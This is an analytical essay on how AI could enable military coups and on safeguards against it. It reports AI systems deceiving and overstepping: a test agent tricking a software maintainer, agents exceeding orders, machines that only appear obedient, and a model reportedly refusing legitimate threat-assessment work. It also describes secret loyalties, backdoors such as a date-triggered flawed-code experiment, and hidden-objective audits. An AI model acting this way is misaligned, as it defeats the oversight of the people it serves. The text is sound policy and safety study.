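Small groups have seized power mostly because the rest of the army stood aside. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson says that if 10 percent of an automated force were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90 percent were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10 percent would be enough to take over. Designers might well choose inaction as the safe response to conflicting orders, which would make a coup easier.

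But automation could also defeat plotters' most effective tactic, which is a broadcast that persuades officers the coup has already succeeded. A robot with firm instructions to defend parliament would follow them regardless of which side was winning. How much of the force a plotter needed to control would then depend on how engineers had programmed the other machines to behave, and past coups are a poor guide to that.

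### The four military routes

Forethought describes four ways to turn military AI against a government. The table also includes some warning signs that it does not list.

| Route | Who could use it | What must exist first | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command structure that favours one person | Head of state, senior officers | Autonomous weapons throughout the official forces | Contracts, public arguments, resignations |
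| Secret loyalty | Mainly AI company leaders; also officials, employees or foreign states | Compromised AI in military machines or in the tools that design them | Audits, colleagues, later tests |
| Hacking | Anyone with a large lead in cyber offence, including a foreign state | Autonomous weapons on networks throughout the forces | Intrusion alarms, machines that misbehave |
| Hidden build-up of arms | AI company leaders, head of state, officials who control procurement | Automated weapons research and factories | Large purchases of parts, test flights, deliveries |

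### A command structure that favours one person

A head of state who wants obedient robots can ask for them openly, because in many countries he is the formal commander of the armed forces. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officials buy robot soldiers in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.

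Davidson told AXRP that it might be entirely legal to program American military robots to follow the president's instructions. He thinks this would violate the intention of the US Constitution, which limits the president's control of the army. But its framers did not foresee robots, and he is not confident that the text forbids it.

Robots that put the law first could still make mistakes. Designers who do not trust a machine to judge the spirit of a law may train it to follow the letter, and a plotter could then use AI advisers to search for a loophole that human officers would reject as absurd. Machines are also likely to know less than people about what is happening around them, so they would be easier to mislead with false reports, much as the GTG-1002 hackers misled Claude.

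This route is the easiest to notice but may be the hardest to stop, because the coup may not happen at any single moment. Davidson imagines a president who never orders a massacre. Drones send one group of protesters home, the president ignores one court ruling and then another, and it gradually becomes clear that nobody can make him obey. Davidson compares this with Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years before Hugo Chávez took office. Over the next two decades, without the use of robots, it lost nearly all its checks on the president.

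The plan fails if legislators or judges require a different command structure before the machines are deployed, or if enough of the force still consists of human units that would resist. A general could follow the same plan if the machines under his command obeyed him over the government, though he would have a weaker claim than a president to their personal obedience.

### Secret loyalties

An AI system with a secret loyalty would do its official job well until it had a chance to help its real master. Forethought thinks leaders of AI companies are best placed to create such a system, especially once AI has replaced many of the engineers who might notice. If defence contractors used a company's AI to design their machines, the loyalty could pass into whatever they built, even if the company made no weapons itself.

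Researchers have trained AI models to have simple hidden behaviours. In an experiment Davidson described to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and insert flaws when told it was 2024. A fixed trigger is much cruder than loyalty to one person, which would require the AI to recognise and serve that person's interests in situations nobody had planned for. Davidson said that AI systems at the time were not clever enough to do this well, and that thorough testing would probably expose one that tried.

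Models have become more capable since then. During AISI's tests in July 2026, an agent tried to trick a software maintainer, using far more elaborate deception than a date trigger. But it was pursuing a test task, and nobody had made it loyal to a person.

A company leader who hides a loyalty in a military AI system risks being found out later, unlike a president who acts openly. Somebody who kept a copy of the system could find the loyalty years later with a better test, and the leader would have no innocent explanation. The variety of systems in a real army could also make hidden control harder to achieve. Davidson told AXRP that he expects hundreds of different AI systems to run hundreds of kinds of equipment. He doubts that anyone can predict whether hidden control could extend through all of them, particularly because armed forces already look for foreign spies among their suppliers.

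### Hacking the force

The hacking route works even if the army has a sound command structure and honest suppliers. In Forethought's scenario, a government restricts the most dangerous cyber capabilities to a few senior officials, including the president. When the legislature opposes the president, he hacks into many of the army's machines at once, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law.

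*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that foreign enemies would find such an attack especially attractive, because it could give them control of a force as well as take it from its owner. A foreign government might still struggle to use that force to rule, because it would have to find local people willing to govern on its behalf or send its own people.

A plotter at home may only need to disable the military's robots. Forethought notes that several of its methods could also stop machines from opposing a coup without giving the plotter control of them. Someone with one loyal battalion could then seize the capital while the robots that might have stopped him stood idle. Disabling machines is generally easier than commanding them, so a coup that combines soldiers with hacking seems more likely than one that relies on hijacked robots alone. It would fail if enough units had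 separate networks, or officers who could fight without their software.

Forethought imagines an even less demanding plan that needs no robots. Most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters break into it and use it to tell them all at once that the army already supports the coup. The message would serve the same purpose as the radio announcement that Singh describes, but each commander would receive it privately from a source he trusts. In 2026 every American combatant command uses Maven, but mainly for targeting and support work, and an officer who received a strange political message could telephone a colleague. The plan becomes more plausible if officers get used to asking software what other units are doing.

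### A hidden build-up of arms

In the last route, the plotter builds his own robots, so the official army doesn't need to have any. A large private army has always been hard to hide, because building one takes many people a long time. Forethought argues that AI which automated both research and factory work would remove the need for most of those people. In its scenario, a government tries to break up an AI company that dominates industry, and the chief executive orders his robot workforce to make tiny drones that attack key officials and then patrol the capital by the thousand.

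A head of state could attempt something similar by building a personal guard through a procurement office with little oversight. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a group outside the state might build an automated army from nothing.

At Ukraine's projected rate of five million FPV drones a year, the country's factories would make 5,000 in about nine hours. But each of those drones needs a pilot, and none can search a ministry or guard a prisoner. A plotter's main difficulty would be secretly developing and testing machines that can do such jobs by themselves. Even Replicator, with open government support, fell far short of its target.

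Davidson is cautious about this route too. He told AXRP that a coup by this route alone depends on the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about what superintelligent AI could do. The historical precedents were also slow. Britain's industrial lead helped it conquer other countries over many decades, whereas a group attempting this kind of coup would have to outbuild its own government before that government could react.

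### Taking a capital and governing a country

Plotters can take a capital by controlling a few buildings and a few commanders for perhaps a night, but to govern they need people to collect taxes, run power stations and turn up for work for years. Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular throughout society that it handed power back to a more democratic government.

Plotters can sometimes solve this problem without machines. Rawlings started with ten soldiers, and people throughout the state then worked for him, as they often do once a new ruler looks secure. But he had to keep enough of them satisfied, which gave them some influence over how he ruled.

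Forethought fears that AI could remove that influence as well. A ruler with AI workers could ignore strikes and eventually replace even the allies who helped him take power. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict protests and break them up before they put pressure on the government.

These measures require automating much of the economy and the police, a far larger task than building enough robots to surround a parliament. For some years, therefore, someone might be able to seize power with machines but still need people to govern. He would have to bargain with nurses, engineers and tax officials, though he might no longer have to if he stayed in office until machines could do their work.

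### Objections and replies

Armies are cautious about autonomous weapons, partly because a weapon that misjudges its target can kill their own troops. Forethought replies that competition and crises will overcome this caution. A deeper objection is that the technology may keep disappointing. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) observes that the AI revolution has seemed imminent for nearly a century. It argues that commercial AI depends on stable institutions, and that the complexity and uncertainty of war tend to defeat ambitious automation.

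That is a good reason to doubt forecasts of robot armies that can win wars, but a weaker reason to doubt that robots could help in a coup. A capital in peacetime is a much easier environment than a battlefield, because the streets are mapped, the satellite signal works and nobody is jamming the radios. Robots that would be useless against a foreign army might therefore be good enough to close the roads around a parliament.

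Another objection is that rival services and suppliers would check each other. Davidson knew of no case in which a weapons manufacturer had used its own products to stage a coup. He attributes this to manufacturers needing soldiers to operate their weapons and each supplying only part of a country's arsenal. He thinks AI could change both. Autonomous weapons would not need the soldiers, and ten manufacturers would offer little protection if they all used one company's AI to design their machines. He accepts that two independent AI developers could make a large difference, since each could check the other's systems for secret loyalties.

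Opponents of a coup could also use AI to resist it, at least if their systems were as good as the plotters'. They would not have such systems if the plotters had exclusive access to them. Even equally good AI may not help against a head of state whom the machines openly obey, because opponents cannot install their own software on robots that the government owns.

The need for human mechanics is a more practical obstacle. Forethought assumes that AI will eventually do physical work too, so its most extreme scenarios have no mechanics who could refuse. Until then, mechanics who refuse to work could make it hard to keep control of a capital, though they probably couldn't make it hard to seize in the first place.

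Finally, the AI might not obey the plotters. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, argued that a company able to create a secret loyalty to itself should also worry that the AI was secretly disloyal to it. An executive with a comfortable life might not accept even a 1 in 20 chance of handing power to a machine. Davidson replied that a company which had already decided to sell the AI widely must have accepted most of that risk. He also expects a large research effort to make deliberate secret loyalties possible before AI systems can hide goals of their own. But he conceded Filan's point that a plotter would want to get his AI into the army faster than his rivals' AI, so a real fear of losing control could hold him back.

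Obviously unreliable AI, such as the agents that exceeded their orders in 2026, should deter plotters. AI that only appears obedient would not deter them, and it could still bring down the government. Forethought points out that a coup using such AI could succeed for a while before the machines turned on the person who launched it.

### How likely is it?

Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was roughly 10 percent, a figure he called "very made up". He thought it likely that a few companies would control the most powerful AI and that their leaders would want more influence. He was less sure that anyone would take an outrageous step such as creating a secret loyalty, or that the plan would work technically. He suggested that two uncertain steps might each have a 40 percent chance.

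Two steps at 40 percent each multiply to 16 percent, not 10. Davidson wondered whether the figure should be higher, since a president and a company offer separate routes. If each had an independent 10 percent chance, the total would be 19 percent. He also gave no date by which the coup might happen. The number is best read as a sign that he takes the danger seriously, and it isn't comparable to a forecast based on past cases.

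He considers the risk greater in countries such as China and Russia, where the leader has already removed most of the checks on his power. Automation there could make the leader much harder to remove without anything that people would call a coup.

### What forces can do in late 2026

The premise about rivalry has better evidence than the others, because fear of falling behind is already one reason governments buy robots. So far, however, competition has mostly produced remote-controlled machines and has not led any army to replace its soldiers with autonomous machines.

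AI can replace soldiers only in particular jobs. Ukraine's robots are useful mainly for carrying supplies, while an automated coup would need machines that can enter a parliament, find the speaker and detain him.

Control of AI is fairly concentrated, but the leading firms compete with each other, and open-weight models trail theirs by months, at least on cyber tasks. A plotter would therefore probably have only a short lead, and the defenders might have the same tools.

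Forethought says that singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access become serious risk factors only with AI much more advanced than that of 2025. For singular and secret loyalties, armies or governments must also have deployed such AI widely. Forethought thought the military systems of 2025 were not autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to be a serious risk. Robot fleets have grown since, but people still steer most of the machines remotely.

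A plot becomes easier to hide as each operator can control more machines, so full autonomy may not be the right threshold to watch. Suppose a plotter wants to use 1,000 drones, and each operator he recruits has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting him. With one drone per operator, he needs 1,000 people, and his chance of keeping the secret is about 1 in 23,000. With 20 drones per operator, he needs 50 people, and his chance is 61 percent. With 100 per operator, he needs ten people, and his chance is 90 percent. Single operators have already controlled groups of 20 and of 100 in exercises, though not in combat.

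## Keeping an automated force under lawful control

Most existing rules on military robots aim to stop machines from killing the wrong people in a war, such as foreign civilians or soldiers near a faulty weapon. Few deal with a president or general who turns machines that work as intended against his own parliament.

### American rules on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force. It also requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development starts and again before troops receive them. Testers must check that the weapons work against an enemy who adapts, and the people who use them must follow the law of war.

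Nobody has formally defined what level of human judgment is "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the term was deliberately vague because the right amount of judgment varies with the situation. Just Security also points to a gap in the rule that lets semi-autonomous weapons attack a specific group of targets. If an officer sends drones after a formation of tanks and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation, or whether the officer is responsible if they choose wrongly.

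These are problems of accuracy and blame in battle. A weapon that reliably hits the people its commander selects could meet every engineering requirement in the directive even if those people are opposition politicians rather than enemy soldiers.

The directive is also easy to change, because it is department policy and not a statute. The defence secretary can rewrite it, and his deputy can waive the senior review when the military has an urgent need. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and yearly reviews after that. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide.

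Congress may turn parts of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft defence policy bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The draft would require that people be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control. The military would have to keep records of how each weapon selects its targets, and a central register of failures and near misses. The draft would also ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

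Investigators could use the records to trace an unlawful attack, at home as well as abroad, to the person who ordered it. But the draft broadly endorses autonomous weapons and is less specific about domestic surveillance than several rival bills from Democrats.

Congress had not passed the bill by late November. Senator Tim Kaine expected lawmakers to settle it together with the defence spending bill (Defense Daily, *Kaine*). If it fails, the language on autonomy will probably return, because its co-author, Jack Reed, is in line to chair the committee from January 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026).

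Some reports overstate Congress's control over the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create the command under existing law and must notify Congress within 60 days. The Senate would still have to confirm its four-star commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. These checks do not limit how many machines one commander may direct.

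### Using the military at home

The main American limits on using the military at home are statutes that Congress wrote with soldiers in mind. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. The act punishes whoever uses the armed forces this way, so an official who sent Army robots to arrest protesters would probably break it, just as he would by sending soldiers.

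The Posse Comitatus Act has wide exceptions. Under the Insurrection Act, a president can send troops into a state that has not requested them if he considers that rebellion or obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. Judges have traditionally left much of that decision to him. The Posse Comitatus Act also does not cover National Guard units under a governor's command, or civilian agencies such as the Border Patrol. Federal prosecutors, who work for the president, have almost never used the act.

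Courts can still intervene. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let President Trump deploy the National Guard in the Chicago area while a lawsuit continued, because the government had not shown that it had the legal authority. But a ruling restrains a force only if the people who control it comply. Soldiers who hear about a ruling can refuse to deploy, whereas robots would carry on until somebody sent them new instructions.

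The wording of some old laws may not cover machines at all. Another federal law forbids officials to station "troops or armed men" at a polling place, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. An armed robot is not a man, so a court would have to decide whether it counts as troops. Congress could close that gap with a few words, preferably before an election is under way.

Civilian agencies set some of their own limits on AI, and they can loosen them. Department of Homeland Security policy forbids staff to rely solely on AI output for an arrest or a search. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, a later revision lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the policy, including the prohibitions, if the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy. The officer must document the reasons but doesn't need the agreement of anyone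 outside the government.

### The Geneva talks

In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva. Anews reports that they gave a group of government experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. In 2028 the experts will recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or something weaker.

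Many countries had wanted to start negotiating a treaty at once. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal talks on binding rules, and around 100 countries supported such rules, according to Khaama Press. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots has suggested moving the talks to the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in one of the Assembly's committees that called for negotiations. A treaty could then go ahead without the main military powers, but it would not bind them. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons came about this way, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

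Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity, Anews reports. The experts now have a mandate to write an instrument, but no state has yet accepted any new obligation.

Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons would do little to prevent a coup. The government experts discussing these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have the task of applying international humanitarian law, which governs whom an army may attack in an armed conflict and how much care it must take to spare civilians. The convention, as amended in 2001, does not apply to riots and similar disturbances that fall short of armed conflict, so it probably would not cover robots that surrounded a parliament in peacetime. Rules on autonomous weapons would also not cover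 remotely steered robots, even if their operators' orders were unlawful.

The treaty could still help indirectly. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and a government that never bought such weapons for war would not have them to use at home.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Proposals to prevent coups mostly concern how the machines are designed, bought and commanded. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. But it argues that some are hard for one person to remove, and that some leaders will consider a coup only if they see an easy opportunity.

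The most direct safeguard is to build machines that refuse to help with a coup. Forethought recommends that AI developers put rules against this in their systems and their government contracts, and train the systems to follow the law. Such a machine would have to judge whether an order is lawful, and it would sometimes be wrong.

Suppose an army issues 10,000 orders in a month, of which 10 are unlawful. If its machines refuse 90 percent of the unlawful orders and 1 percent of the lawful ones, they will refuse 9 orders correctly and about 100 by mistake. A commander who loses a battle because of one of those mistakes will demand an override, and a coup plotter could use it too.

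Military law generally presumes that orders are lawful and requires soldiers to refuse only those that are plainly illegal. Designers could set the same threshold for machines, which would reduce mistaken refusals. But the machines would then obey a leader who broke the law in small steps, none of them plainly illegal.

A simpler design would lock a robot's weapons whenever it is inside its own country, unless several officials release them. The robot would need only a way to determine its location. Such a lock would limit military operations only modestly for the United States, which fights its wars abroad. Ukraine would have had to release the weapons on the first day of the invasion and keep them unlocked for years. An attacker who sent the robot false position signals might also unlock its weapons, or lock them in the middle of a battle.

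A plotter could also give the robots false information, for example by reporting that terrorists had seized parliament. Engineers could design the robots to require a digitally signed confirmation from the speaker or a court before entering, so the plotter would also have to steal a signing key.

Anyone who can install software can remove these limits. A president could order the armed forces to replace a version that refuses an order with one that obeys it. The June memorandum requires military AI to be "steerable, and controllable", and bars any company from being able to block the use of a system that American forces depend on. However, it defines the chain of command as serving "a lawful objective", so the Pentagon could ask for machines that refuse unlawful orders without contradicting the memorandum. A machine would probably conflict with the memorandum if its supplier had decided which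 orders it refuses.

### Approval by several officials

Shared approval means that machines carry out certain orders only if several officials agree. American nuclear missile crews work in pairs so that one officer cannot launch alone. This protects against a rogue officer but not against the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent. Shared approval can restrain a head of government only if it also applies to that leader's own orders.

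Engineers could split a digital key among five officials so that any three of them together can authorise an order. Suppose each official has a 20 percent chance of wrongly approving an unlawful order. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three approve it is:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

If an order needs approval from any three of five officials, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of approving an unlawful one, the risk that an unlawful order is authorised is 5.8 percent, compared with 20 percent if a single official decided alone. Lawful orders need not become harder to authorise, because the commander can do without two of the five. If each official is independently reachable 90 percent of the time, at least three are reachable 99 percent of the time.

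| Approvals needed | Chance that an unlawful order passes | Chance that enough officials are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% | 90% |
| 2 of 3 | 10.4% | 97.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 59.0% |

Requiring approval from three or four out of five officials is better than relying on one, because no official can misuse the force alone and the force can still act if one of them is killed. Requiring all five to approve is dangerous, because an enemy could paralyse the force by killing one of them.

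These figures assume that the officials decide independently. If one forged intelligence report has a 10 percent chance of persuading all five, the risk under the three-of-five rule rises from 5.8 to about 15 percent. Officials therefore need separate sources of information. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article on the Australian Army, gives a small example of checking against a separate source. Artillery units use a computer to calculate how to aim, but soldiers must verify the result by hand against maps before anyone fires.

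A leader who appoints all five officials can defeat the rule by choosing people who will approve whatever he wants. Three loyal appointees are enough to guarantee that his unlawful order passes. With two, the chance is 49 percent, and with one it is 18 percent.

Parliament, the courts and the opposition could each choose some of the officials, and the law could prevent the leader from dismissing them. He might still take control of those institutions one at a time, but that would take years and people would see it happening.

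Requiring five people to vote on an order delays military action. They cannot vote on every incoming missile, so the rule suits rare decisions, such as using armed robots at home or giving one commander control of a large part of the fleet. It should also cover software updates for the whole fleet, because a programmer who could install an update alone could delete the approval rule.

Approval could also expire, so that robots deployed at home stopped after 48 hours unless the officials renewed it. A plotter would then have to keep winning approval to hold the capital. In Seoul in 2024, lawmakers had to get past soldiers and police to vote down martial law, whereas under this rule they would only have had to withhold their consent. In an invasion, however, an enemy who cut the officials' communications for two days could also stop the defenders' robots.

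### Several suppliers

Forethought recommends buying military AI from several suppliers, which makes it less likely that one company's hidden loyalty, or one flaw, affects the whole force. But this can help a plotter who needs only part of the force, as the earlier calculation about cyber attacks showed. A government that fears a coup would have to divide the machines so that no single supplier's share could take the capital.

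American policy already favours using several suppliers, but the aim is to protect the military if one company fails or refuses to cooperate. The June memorandum criticised "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and gave agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt advanced models from several companies. Having several suppliers does not protect citizens from a president if every company's machines obey the president's orders.

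Having several suppliers checks a leader only if some of them would build machines that refuse his orders. The memorandum makes this less likely because it requires agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. Purchasing officials could keep five suppliers and still remove the safeguard by choosing five that accept the same terms. Mergers could also reduce the number of suppliers without any official decision. Using several suppliers also requires more spare parts, training and mechanics.

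### Audits for hidden loyalties

An audit for hidden loyalties would examine the AI model, its training data and the code used to train it. Inspectors could also simulate a constitutional crisis, with different people giving the orders, and see whether the model favours one of them.

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The team that failed could only question the model, without access to its inner workings or training data. The objective was to exploit flaws in the system that scored the model's answers, which is much simpler than loyalty to a person. Still, the result suggests that military auditors should insist on full access, and that testing a finished robot may not be enough.

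MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes Pentagon guidance that took effect in September 2026 and would help auditors. A person has to review and approve AI-written changes to critical security or safety functions, and developers have to record which models and important datasets they used. If investigators later found a hidden loyalty in one coding tool, those records could show which programs it had helped to write. But the guidance is meant to catch ordinary bugs and security flaws, and a reviewer looking for bugs could easily miss a carefully hidden loyalty.

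Audits take time, and each one covers only one version of the software. If an enemy changes its jamming every two weeks and a full audit takes three, the robots will always fight with outdated software. An army could use quicker checks for small repairs and save full audits for changes to the code that determines whom the machines obey. Someone would have to verify that the small repairs didn't alter that code.

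A leader can weaken audits by appointing compliant inspectors or cutting their budget. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's 2027 request would cut the budget of its operational testing office by two thirds, while the Senate draft would make the same office responsible for checking autonomous weapons. A president would have less control over auditors who reported to Congress, but could still try to keep them away from secret programmes.

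### A minimum of human units

A law could reserve part of the force for people. In the earlier example, a leader needed seven of ten units to obey, and each human unit had an even chance of obeying. With five obedient machine units, his chance of success was 81 percent. If the law allowed only two machine units, his chance would fall to 36 percent.

Counting human units can mislead, because a battalion with rifles could not stop a thousand armed drones. The human units would need jammers, air defences and communications that do not run on the same software as the machines, as well as officers who can plan without software. To maintain that skill, *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* recommends exercises in which the software gives plausible but wrong advice.

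This safeguard may have the largest military drawback, since it keeps people in jobs that could kill them. South Korea may also lack the recruits to fill a large human quota. A less demanding version would send robots to the front and keep people for duties at home, such as guarding parliament. But the human guards would then be the armed force closest to the government, and could attempt a coup themselves. They could also serve a leader against the law, as the Presidential Security Service did when it obstructed Yoon's arrest.

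A government could abandon the minimum without repealing it, by failing to recruit. Infantry battalions would still exist on paper but have fewer and fewer soldiers. A legislature could respond by releasing money for new robots only when the army had filled its human posts, which would give generals who want robots a reason to recruit.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also limit how militaries use their systems. Anthropic's attempt to do so led to one of the main legal disputes over military AI in 2026. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on keeping its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

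After the talks failed, Hegseth announced in February 2026 that the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He issued the formal decision four days later, on 3 March (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The Pentagon based the decision on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

One law narrowly defines a supply-chain risk as an adversary that might sabotage or subvert government systems. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the Pentagon had misused this law against Anthropic. She found that officials had no sound reason to expect sabotage and wanted to make an example of the company for criticising the government, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

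The other law is broader and covers any person able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology, as PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the label under this law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing national-security work. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that they were irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly and honestly.

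The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Other federal agencies can still use Anthropic's products.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

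By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, because full-court rehearings are rare.

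The Pentagon's best argument is that commanders have to know in advance what their software will do. PJ Media reports that, according to the court record, Claude had refused some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. Those refusals seem to go beyond the two uses in dispute. Voters also cannot remove a company's chief executive, who may have interests of his own, whereas a president who misuses the army has to face Congress, the courts and an election, if those checks still work.

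Anthropic argues that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets on their own. A manufacturer may well know its product's weaknesses better than the customer does. Seventeen former national security officials who served under presidents of both parties supported the company in court. They argued that AI developers will avoid building safeguards if the Pentagon can blacklist them for any safeguard it dislikes.

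An "all lawful uses" standard also restricts the government less than it seems to, because no American statute bans fully autonomous weapons, and agencies can buy records of people's movements from data brokers without a warrant.

If a supplier openly states what it will refuse to do before it signs a contract, the government can buy from someone else. But a supplier that could secretly change or disable the software during a war would have power over the army, which any government has good reason to prevent.

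The June memorandum deals with both kinds of refusal, though lawyers may disagree about how far it goes. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) describes it as an order to end contracts with companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products, but the text requires a repeated pattern of conduct and allows exceptions. The memorandum also forbids unlawful surveillance, but the privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses its assurances about civil liberties as lip service.

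A supplier's limits are a weak safeguard against a determined government, which can switch to a company that sets none. Such limits can still delay the government and draw public attention to its plans. A statute would be a stronger safeguard and have better democratic authority. If Congress restricted mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, permission for "all lawful uses" would already exclude what Anthropic refused to allow. The Senate draft would not go that far, because it permits autonomous weapons and addresses surveillance less fully than the bills it displaced.
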